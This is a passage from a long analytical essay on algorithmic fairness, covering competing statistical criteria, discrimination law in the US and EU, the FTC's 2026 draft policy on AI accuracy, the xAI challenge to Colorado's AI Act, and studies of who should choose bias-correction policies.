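| Cars that police search | Searches that find drugs: C | D | Innocent drivers searched: C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above 20% in both groups | 80% | 30% | 18% | 44% |
| All cars in C, those above 20% in D | 45% | 30% | 100% | 44% |

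In the first row, the police apply the same standard to everyone, but they search innocent drivers in D more than twice as often as those in C. In the second row, they discriminate against C, yet their searches of C find drugs more often than their searches of D. An auditor who looked only at how often searches succeeded would suspect discrimination against D in both cases.

False-positive rates can also fall without anyone being better off. As *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out, police can lower the rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then classifies as low-risk. In the COMPAS data, 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested had high-risk scores, a false-positive rate of 44.9%. If police had arrested another 1,637 black people who got low-risk scores and were never rearrested, the rate would have fallen to 23.5%, matching the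 rate for white defendants, but the same 805 people would still have had high-risk scores.

Comparing people at the margin avoids these problems, but only if the risk estimates are sound, and those depend on which features and outcome the designer chooses. For example, a bank that deliberately scores people by postcode can apply one threshold to everyone and still discriminate.

### Criteria as evidence

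Fleisher concludes that none of the criteria is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but each can provide evidence of it. Similarly, fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a murderer might wear gloves and an innocent person might have touched the weapon. To use a criterion, an auditor should ask what results a fair system would produce in the circumstances, then check whether the actual results match.

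Suppose a company offers a score that helps people judge whether they can afford a loan. If the score is fair, a given score should mean the same for black and white users, so an auditor who finds poor calibration would have reason to be suspicious. Unequal false-positive rates would not be suspicious if the groups' base rates differ, because the auditor should expect them even from a fair score.

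On this view, statistical criteria are evidence about whether a model is fair, and evidence can conflict. When it does, an auditor has to decide which evidence is stronger, not which moral demand to violate. Fleisher argues that in the COMPAS case, the unequal false-positive rates matter more than calibration because they show who is harmed by unnecessary detention.

I think this gives the false-positive rates too much weight as evidence about the tool. If a score is calibrated and the base rates differ, its error rates can't all be equal, so measuring them shows how large the burden is but adds little evidence about whether the tool is biased. The difference in base rates may still be evidence of injustice elsewhere, such as unequal opportunities or biased policing, as Fleisher also argues.

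Fleisher's account also explains why forcing a model to meet a criterion may not make it fairer. A court could equalise the COMPAS false-positive rates by giving high-risk scores to about 318 more white defendants who would not be rearrested. This would remove the evidence of a problem without helping any black defendants.

### Changing the decision and its stakes

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects to judging fairness only at the moment of decision. A perfect risk tool would satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute, but it would label 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in Broward County as high-risk. If judges detained everyone with that label, they would detain black defendants at a higher rate because of a difference in risk that Green attributes to past and present oppression.

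Green proposes two kinds of reform. The first reduces the differences between groups before anyone makes a decision, for example through better access to education and housing. The second reduces the harm from a bad score, for example by having courts offer support instead of detention. Green reports that several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, also argues that fairness requires more than equal accuracy, which most prominent criteria measure in some form.

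These reforms don't remove the mathematical conflict, but they can make it matter less. If a court used COMPAS scores to offer counselling, the false-positive rates would still be unequal, but an unnecessary offer of counselling does far less harm than an unnecessary week in jail. A court that detains anyone on the basis of risk still has to choose a threshold, though, and Green's approach gives little guidance on where to set it.

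Hedden also supports remedies outside the model. A congestion charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, but a city can keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a government could leave a fair predictor unchanged and reduce inequality through criminal justice reform or separate decision thresholds. Hedden accepts that if such measures are politically impossible, there can be good reason to alter even a fair predictor.

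### Measuring welfare

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most fairness criteria reflect the interests of the decision-maker. Suppose a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to its profits. It passes over two black employees because the algorithm predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist could conclude that the algorithm isn't biased, because it maximises profit. Kasy would instead consider how the promotions affect people's lives, and give more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

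One way to do this is to average v(Y) over everyone, where Y is a person's welfare and v is a function that rises more slowly as Y increases. If v is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 16 to 25 increases v(Y) by 1, while raising it from 100 to 109 increases v(Y) by only 0.44.

Even without such weights, this approach requires information that fairness criteria leave out. If the bank lends to the 440 people in B who pass its test, 320 repay and 120 default. Suppose every repaid loan improves the borrower's welfare by one unit. The loans do more good than harm if each default reduces welfare by two units (320 − 240 = 80), but more harm than good if it reduces welfare by three (320 − 360 = −40). The selection rates, error rates and calibration are the same in both cases.

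Kasy also claims that the contradictions between fairness criteria disappear when profits are maximised. This is true only when predictions are nearly perfect. Kasy proves a limit on the gap between two groups' true-positive rates, based on how much profit the decision-maker loses through mistakes. The bank's test misclassifies 20% of applicants. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the formula allows a gap of up to 167 percentage points, which rules out nothing. It would guarantee a gap below five points only if the bank misclassified fewer than 0.6% of applicants.

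The welfare approach replaces the conflict between criteria with a trade-off between different people's interests, and Kasy allows the decision-maker's profits to count too. Those interests are difficult to measure. A bank, for example, would have to follow its borrowers and estimate how they would have fared without a loan.

Adding up everyone's welfare can also hide unfairness to the people being judged. Aziz Huq argues that courts should consider how risk scores affect black people as a whole, including potential crime victims as well as defendants. Hellman objects that benefits to some members of a group can't cancel unfairness to others. In the exam example, the low grades of well-prepared men could help unprepared men who never took the exam, by reducing competition for jobs, but the exam would still be unfair to the men who deserved an A. Hellman is right that those men are treated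 unfairly, but a court choosing between two equally accurate tools would still have good reason to prefer the one that does less harm overall.

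## What does the law now require or forbid?

Legislators and courts have already had to choose between accurate prediction and equal treatment, and they have made different choices. In the European Union, insurers may not charge men and women different prices even when their risks differ. In the United States, the federal government now argues that correcting a model for group differences can be unlawful, while some states still hold lenders and employers liable for leaving unjustified differences uncorrected.

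### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when a bank refuses an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means burdening one group through a neutral practice that lacks adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about an employer that required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them.

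Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a worker must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well, causes less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a court applied the same steps to the bank whose test selects 56% of group A and 44% of group B. Applicants from B would point to the 12-point gap, and the bank would answer that its test predicts repayment. The applicants could then propose another test that predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap. The bank therefore doesn't have to equalise its selection rates, but it needs a good reason for the difference.

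Setting separate thresholds is the simplest way to close the gap and also the riskiest legally. In the earlier noisy-score example, thresholds of 0.28 for A and −0.28 for B equalised the selection rates. With a score of 0.1, a member of B would then get a loan and a member of A would not, which is disparate treatment. In employment, the 1991 act explicitly bans adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

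Discarding a test because of its results can be unlawful too. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, then threw out the results because no black candidate would have been promoted immediately. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. It held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact.

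Some corrections use group labels only while engineers are building the model. For example, a bank could train several group-blind models, use the labels to measure each one's selection gap, and, among those that predict equally well, pick the one with the smallest gap. Two applicants with the same record would still get the same score. This approach is much easier to defend than separate thresholds, but how far the law allows developers to consider group membership remains disputed.

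### Giving up a valid statistic

The EU's ban on using sex to set insurance prices came from a 2011 ruling known as *Test-Achats*. A 2004 directive had prohibited sex discrimination in access to goods and services, but let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged Belgium's use of the exemption. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption, effective 21 December 2012.

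The court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date would defeat its aim of equal treatment. The court did not find the insurers' statistics wrong.

Suppose young men cost a car insurer an average of €900 a year in claims and young women €500. With equal numbers of each, a single price of €700 covers the claims. Each woman then pays €200 more than her group's average cost, and each man €200 less than his. If the higher price leads some women not to drive, and men become 60% of the customers, the break-even price rises to €740.

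Insurers could still use many proxies for sex. In guidelines issued later in 2011, the European Commission accepted factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, it said insurers could charge more for cars with larger engines, even though men are more likely to drive them. Insurers therefore lose only the predictive information that sex adds to the other features.

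US employers cannot require women to pay more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. Los Angeles's water and power department had required women to pay about 15% more for this reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled that the extra payment was illegal sex discrimination. States mostly regulate the insurance that people buy for themselves, and many allow insurers to take a customer's sex into account.

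Under federal credit rules, a statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age but may not count being 62 or older against them. So even within one country, how the law treats an accurate group statistic depends on the trait and the product.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. An executive order can change what agencies enforce and how they interpret the law, but it cannot repeal an act of Congress.

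The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs lending, does not mention disparate impact, but the regulation that implements it had long recognised an "effects test". A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since 21 July 2026, ended effects-based liability under the Act. Disparate treatment remains illegal, including choosing a neutral-looking proxy in order to exclude a group.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, followed on 7 August. According to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*, the commission said it had no authority to bring disparate impact claims under the credit act or under Section 5 of the FTC Act, its main consumer-protection power. It also reviewed past cases and eased obligations in its settlements with Napleton, Passport Auto Group and a person formerly associated with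 Coulter Motor Company.

These changes don't end private lawsuits over employment. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man was turned down for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. A federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed.

State law also still applies, and the FTC says its August statement does not override it, so a lender can satisfy its federal regulators and still face a state lawsuit over the same model. In July 2025, for example, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the college they had attended. The dispute was about a proxy that may well help to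 predict repayment in its own right. State attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026.

### The FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which presents state laws against disparate impact as a threat to truthful AI output. It criticises a Colorado law that "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the FTC to issue a statement on state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs" (quoted in FTC, 2026).

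The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It released the draft on 1 July, and comments closed on 31 July.

According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC thinks that companies that market AI as a problem-solving tool promise, openly or by implication, the best output their technology can reasonably produce. As evidence that consumers trust this promise, the FTC cites a developer's finding that more than 90% of the time they accept outputs without checking them. It concludes that a reasonable consumer expects accuracy unless told otherwise, so a company that deliberately and secretly steers outputs towards another goal is probably deceiving its customers.

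One of the FTC's examples of deception is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct supposed "historical injustices." The company's motive doesn't matter, so altering outputs to comply with a state law could also be deceptive. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC generally does not have the same concern about hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limitations.

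A company can avoid liability by telling customers about the other goal, but a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. The FTC also argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the FTC Act, which prevails.

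### What commenters accept and reject

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to January 2021, accepts several parts of this argument in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He agrees that consumers who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues aims they would not expect, that good motives don't excuse deception, that fine print doesn't cure it, and that hallucinations are a separate matter.

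But Sayyed finds the evidence weak. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train it. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several goals at once and that consumers often expect this, yet it gives no workable test for deciding which undisclosed goals are deceptive. Its main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

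Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle in one political direction. The FTC's examples include "equity" and the avoidance of disparate impact, but it exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. An undisclosed safety limit also steers users away from what they asked for. He would apply the same rule to every hidden goal, but only with evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them.

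Sayyed's strongest objection is that a company can obey both Colorado law and the federal ban on deception. It can change its model to comply with Colorado law and tell its customers that it has done so, and the FTC accepts that adequate disclosure prevents deception.

The ACLU rejects the theory more broadly. It argues that refusing someone a job or a loan is conduct, not speech, so a law against discriminatory refusals doesn't restrict truthful speech any more than a law against selling contraband does. It adds that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to obey discrimination law, and cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults thought AI should treat people fairly, although this shows what people want rather than what they expect.

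Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), focus on what models write. They compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers must either change their editorial practices or carry a prominent warning that they put ideology before accuracy. They warn that a future commission could use the same power to police answers about climate science or vaccines. They also point out that the companies the FTC quotes advertise different aims, with xAI calling its Grok model "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

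The groups would prefer companies to disclose facts, such as a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer writes). That would tell users about some deliberate steering without making a company say that its values conflict with accuracy. But it would reveal little about steering through training, the kind in the FTC's example.

Other commenters had related concerns. ACT, a trade association for app developers, argues that "best output" has no single meaning because a creative-writing tool and an assistant for children have different purposes. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed a joint comment with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia.

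### Is the uncorrected output the truthful one?

The legal dispute stems from the FTC's assumption that correcting a model for bias makes it less truthful. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

Public Knowledge and the other two groups doubt that an uncorrected language model exists. A newly trained model only reproduces patterns in text, and turning it into a useful assistant means choosing which answers to reward. They argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for a medical classifier tested against known diagnoses, a less clear one for a system that evaluates job applications, and none for a language model's behaviour as a whole, though they accept that individual facts in its answers can be right or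 wrong.

The FTC's theory can apply to factual questions, where correcting for bias has sometimes made a model's output less truthful. Debiasing prompts led some language models to replace correct answers about occupations with false ones, and Google's tuning of Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures.

In other cases, the uncorrected output was wrong. ChatGPT generated résumés with a false age gap, and the hospital algorithm predicted costs instead of illness. According to the ACLU, a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

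In the loan example, a group-blind bank that estimates an 80% chance of repayment for everyone who passes the test isn't misstating anything. But a model developer that knew the figure for group B was 72.7% and reported 80% to its customers without disclosing the change would be misstating the risk. That could be deceptive in the way the FTC describes.

By contrast, the bank can change its approval threshold without making a false claim about anyone. If it lowers the threshold from 75%, the most profitable level, to 72%, it approves the people in B who pass and earns less. A bank also isn't deceived when it orders a model with a smaller gap between groups and receives one.

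### Colorado and xAI

The same arguments are now before a federal court in Colorado. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The act required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems, such as those for mortgage lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in both treatment and impact. The act exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

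Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company claimed that the act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that xAI also argued that the act was too vague, regulated companies outside Colorado and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

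On 24 April, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Its complaint bases a constitutional claim on the tension between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Companies must monitor their systems' results and are bound to find some disparities. To avoid liability, the department argues, they will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, and so make decisions with race and sex in mind.

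This argument is strongest against separate thresholds and weaker against corrections such as predicting illness instead of cost, which helped black patients without adding race to the model. The act also covered only unlawful differences, so a gap with a good justification did not necessarily violate it. The diversity exemption is harder to defend, because it let companies favour some groups in ways the act would otherwise have prohibited.

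Colorado agreed to a pause, and on 27 April the court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state adopting final rules.

The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on 14 May. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes it as scaled back. The law may still make developers responsible for other companies' decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that under a draft Polis released in March, a developer would be liable if its product caused discrimination when used as designed. A company that modified the product or used it in an unintended way would be liable instead.

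*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the FTC's proposal. But Sayyed and Inside Privacy both cite the replacement act as the law in question, and Inside Privacy reports that the FTC objects to it because it could make developers liable when their customers discriminate, so the federal dispute has continued despite the repeal.

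The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the attorney general had proposed rules to implement the act and scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October. As of 16 November, the court's docket showed no request for a preliminary injunction and no ruling on the merits.

The pause could therefore continue for months after the act's start date. If Colorado adopted final rules on 15 January, xAI would have until 12 February to file its request. If the court then ruled on 1 June, the attorney general still could not, under the order, pursue any violation that occurred up to 15 June.

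### Sensitive data in the EU

A company often can't find bias without knowing who belongs to which group, a practical problem that EU lawmakers have addressed. EU data-protection law restricts the use of information about race, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a bank that wants to check whether its model misses more good borrowers in one ethnic group may lack the labels it needs.

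Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, permits the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The original act of 2024 had a similar exception in Article 10(5), but only for companies that provide high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025 to extend the exception to companies that use AI and to systems outside the high-risk category.

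Under the 2024 exception, a company could use sensitive data only if it could not correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It had to record why it needed the sensitive data, restrict access to them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. It could not pass them to others.

Permission to use the data for this purpose does not extend to basing decisions on group membership. Under Article 4a, a bank could discover that its model works badly for one ethnic group and retrain it with better features. If it set a lower threshold for that group, it would still have to comply with EU equality law, which prohibits less favourable treatment because of ethnic origin and allows only limited positive action. Similarly, since *Test-Achats*, insurers may know a customer's sex and use it to check their prices, but may not base what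 they charge on it.

Outside the mortgage market, federal rules generally bar US lenders from asking about an applicant's race, so lenders estimate it from surnames and addresses when they test their models for disparities.

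## Who should choose the bias-correction policy?

Discrimination law forbids some corrections and occasionally requires one, but it leaves much of the choice open. Mathematics also narrows the options but doesn't determine which to choose. In the first loan example, the bank can close the gap in selection rates by giving up 4.3 points of accuracy, but somebody has to decide whether it should.

### Five decisions in one

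A bias-correction policy contains at least five decisions, and the same people need not make them all.

| Decision | Example | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups to compare | Race and sex only, or disability and poverty too | A view about who faces injustice |
| Which outcome to predict | Cost of care, or illness | Knowledge of the field and its aims |
| Which criterion to apply | Equal selection rates, or equal true-positive rates | A view about what people are owed |
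| How much accuracy to give up | None, or 4.3 points | Weighing gains and losses for different people |
| Who may see group labels | Auditors only, or loan officers too | Weighing privacy against the need to find bias |

The choice of which outcome a model predicts looks technical, but it can matter more than the choice of fairness criterion. When Obermeyer's team trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, black patients' share of the top 3% of risk scores nearly doubled, even though the team applied no fairness criterion. If engineers had chosen cost before letting patients vote on a criterion, the vote would have come too late to address the main problem.

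### Developers and the organisations that use their models

Developers know their systems best. A company that sells hiring software can train many versions of a model and look for one with a smaller gap between groups and no loss of accuracy, which few of its customers could do. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, and it may not know how each customer will use the model. For example, a hospital that has to ration its scanners may need a different threshold from one that has scanners to spare.

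The developers of general language models have more influence, because one company's default reaches millions of people. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution to describe how their models should behave. Under both, the company sets the outer limits, businesses that build on the model can change its defaults within those limits, and users can change what the businesses leave open. These rules establish who can override whom, but the developer must still decide many particular cases that general principles about fairness don't settle.

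US consumer law may not restrict that judgement much. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that, under the Federal Trade Commission's proposed theory of deception, a company may give its chatbot any political slant as long as the company doesn't claim or imply otherwise.

The organisation that uses a model, such as a bank or employer, knows what its decisions are for and the consequences of each kind of mistake. The main objection to letting it choose the policy is that it may consider only its own losses. For example, a bank that refuses loans to everyone in group B to raise its profit ignores the loss to the 320 people who passed its test and would have repaid.

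A public agency can consult the wrong people even though it has no profit to protect. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's official documents, which describe meetings with "key external stakeholders". These were agency staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Affected families spoke to researchers in a separate 2019 study, but what they said does not appear in the documents as an input to the tool's design.

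### Professionals, lawmakers and users

Professionals often know which outcome a model in their field should predict and how reliable the records are. But they can share a mistake, as doctors did when they used a race multiplier in estimates of kidney function for years. Medical knowledge also gives doctors no special authority to decide how to divide scarce kidneys between groups.

Legislatures can bind companies that would otherwise ignore the people they harm, and voters can remove the legislators. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against relying on existing statutes alone, because laws change slowly and algorithms can disadvantage groups that no statute lists. Courts can apply general rules to new cases, but usually only after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue.

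Lawmakers in different places may also disagree. The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues in its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) that companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model, so the rules of a large state such as California can become national standards. It wants Congress to set a national framework instead. That would remove the conflict between states but also make a bad federal rule harder to avoid.

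Individual users are the natural choice when a decision mainly affects them. Someone who wants pictures of doctors for a story can decide whether the pictures should match real demographic proportions. A recruiter who uses the same model to rank applicants is also a user, but has no better claim than the applicants to decide what treatment of them is fair.

### The case for asking the people affected

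Wong argues that choosing a fairness criterion is a political decision. Every criterion favours some people's interests over others', and the impossibility theorems rule out a criterion that satisfies everyone. Wong therefore appeals to the all-affected principle, which holds that people significantly affected by a decision should have a direct or indirect say in it. For a court's risk tool, that includes defendants and potential victims of crime.

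Wong doesn't expect these people to agree. The proposal borrows four conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing healthcare:

- Decision-makers publish the policy and their reasons. Wong adds that they should explain in plain language who stands to gain and lose.
- The reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could accept as relevant.
- People can challenge the policy, and decision-makers revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
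- A public regulator enforces the other three conditions.

A bank could meet these conditions and still make the final decision itself, so Wong's proposal is less radical than a public vote on equalized odds.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, partly because participation consumes resources and may not be the right response to injustice. Himmelreich would prefer to improve the democratic quality of the administrative bodies that already carry out collective decisions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, warns that companies can co-opt participation for their own ends, and argues for democratic control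 instead.

Wong and Himmelreich disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wong accepts that people's say can be indirect and Himmelreich wants democratic institutions to govern AI. They differ mainly over what direct participation adds. It adds most when affected people know something that officials don't. Boston considered using software to set school start times, and its designers hoped to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. They overlooked the burden on parents with children at several schools, especially poorer parents with inflexible jobs, and the city never adopted the schedule. A few conversations with such parents could have exposed the problem, without asking every resident to help design the software.

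### What people choose when researchers ask them

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which fairness criterion best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for a scenario about skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory, and a program picked each next question to distinguish between four criteria within 20 answers.

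In the crime scenario, 80% of participants gave answers that matched independence, which requires equal selection rates, as did 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and accuracy in the cancer scenario. In a smaller test that displayed the figures for each criterion, 17 of 20 participants matched independence in the crime scenario and 9 of 20 did in the cancer scenario. The researchers write that most participants still matched independence, but that is true only for the crime scenario.

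Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) got a different answer from longer interviews in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. They spoke with eight social-work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each about a tool like Allegheny County's, using synthetic cases based on the county's data. Participants considered whether a fair tool should meet each of three criteria for five traits, including the child's age and the family's race. They endorsed separation in 66.7% of their answers, independence in 43.3%, and leaving the trait out of the model in 41.7%.

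Participants could endorse more than one criterion. For the child's gender, eight of the twelve endorsed separation and seven endorsed independence, so at least three endorsed both. If maltreatment rates differ between girls and boys, no informative tool can satisfy both criteria. Opinions also varied by trait. Half the participants wanted the tool to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore age, because many thought that children too young to speak were at greater risk.

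Twelve people can't represent social workers or parents in general. The online sample was larger but also unrepresentative, because 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population. The tasks also differed, since the online workers saw ten coloured figures, in which unequal predictions are easier to spot at a glance than unequal error rates, while Cheng's team explained each criterion with diagrams. The two studies therefore don't establish that the public favours either criterion.

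*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises a more basic objection, that such research implicitly treats people as good judges of what is fair. A majority can be wrong about fairness, but the democratic argument doesn't require people to be right, just as citizens don't have to prove their views correct before they vote. It does require that they understand what they are choosing, including what they would give up.

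### Choices that come with a price

In their main experiment, Srivastava's team compared only equally accurate algorithms, so participants could favour equality without giving up accuracy. In a separate survey, the team asked which of three algorithms was ethically preferable.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
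| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high, as in predicting skin cancer, than when they were low, as in predicting the severity of flu. But the third algorithm is a case of levelling down, because it is less accurate than the first for both women and men. Someone who prefers the first to the third therefore isn't sacrificing women for overall accuracy. The real trade-off is between the first and the second, which is one point more accurate for women and seven points less accurate for men. Many of the people Cheng's team interviewed also preferred unequal accuracy between groups to a loss of overall accuracy.

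In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave 777 people in the United States starker choices. Each participant considered an automated system for prison sentences, mortgages, health insurance or hiring. The options ranged from strong bias with otherwise correct results to no bias with highly incorrect results. For prison sentences, mortgages and insurance, participants significantly preferred strong bias with otherwise correct results.

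This is evidence that people won't accept very inaccurate decisions in return for equality, but not that they would reject a modest loss of accuracy. The four public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied gave up less than one percentage point of precision, and these participants never had the option of such a small loss. The bias in the hiring scenario favoured brunettes, and favouritism by hair colour may trouble people less than favouritism by race. Bosri and colleagues also report that many participants regarded an unfair result as inaccurate in itself, so participants may not all have understood the two sides of the trade-off in the same way.

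### A food charity's algorithm

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let people build the policy rather than only give opinions. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places could mean longer drives, so the charity had to balance need against distance.

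The researchers recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and a program used the answers to build a personal model. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whether to use those or the learned model. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients and awards more points to those it ranks higher. The algorithm then recommends the recipients with the highest totals.

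The participants decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times the influence of each person from a recipient organisation.

The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. According to *WeBuildAI*, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the staff had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68 (0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations). The median trip was also shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15, and more food went to poor areas.

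Participation may not fully explain these good results. The staff had often chosen organisations that came easily to mind, and any algorithm that considered every eligible organisation might have improved on that. Picking recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. To isolate the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed to compare the participatory algorithm with one designed by the staff alone.

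The process was also demanding and incomplete. Only 15 of the 23 participants finished every session, all but one of the group were white, and none of them ate the food. The researchers explain that the people who did generally didn't know how the charity worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

Some preferences changed depending on how people expressed them. One staff member stressed poverty and income when writing general rules, but travel time when comparing particular organisations. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. Showing people a trade-off can thus reveal a conflict in their views, which they need time to resolve.

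### When groups disagree

Some disagreements persist no matter how carefully researchers ask. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. One group read about an algorithm that treated everyone equally, another about one that favoured historically marginalised people over others with similar records, and a third about one that favoured historically privileged people. The researchers did not tell a fourth group whom the algorithm favoured.

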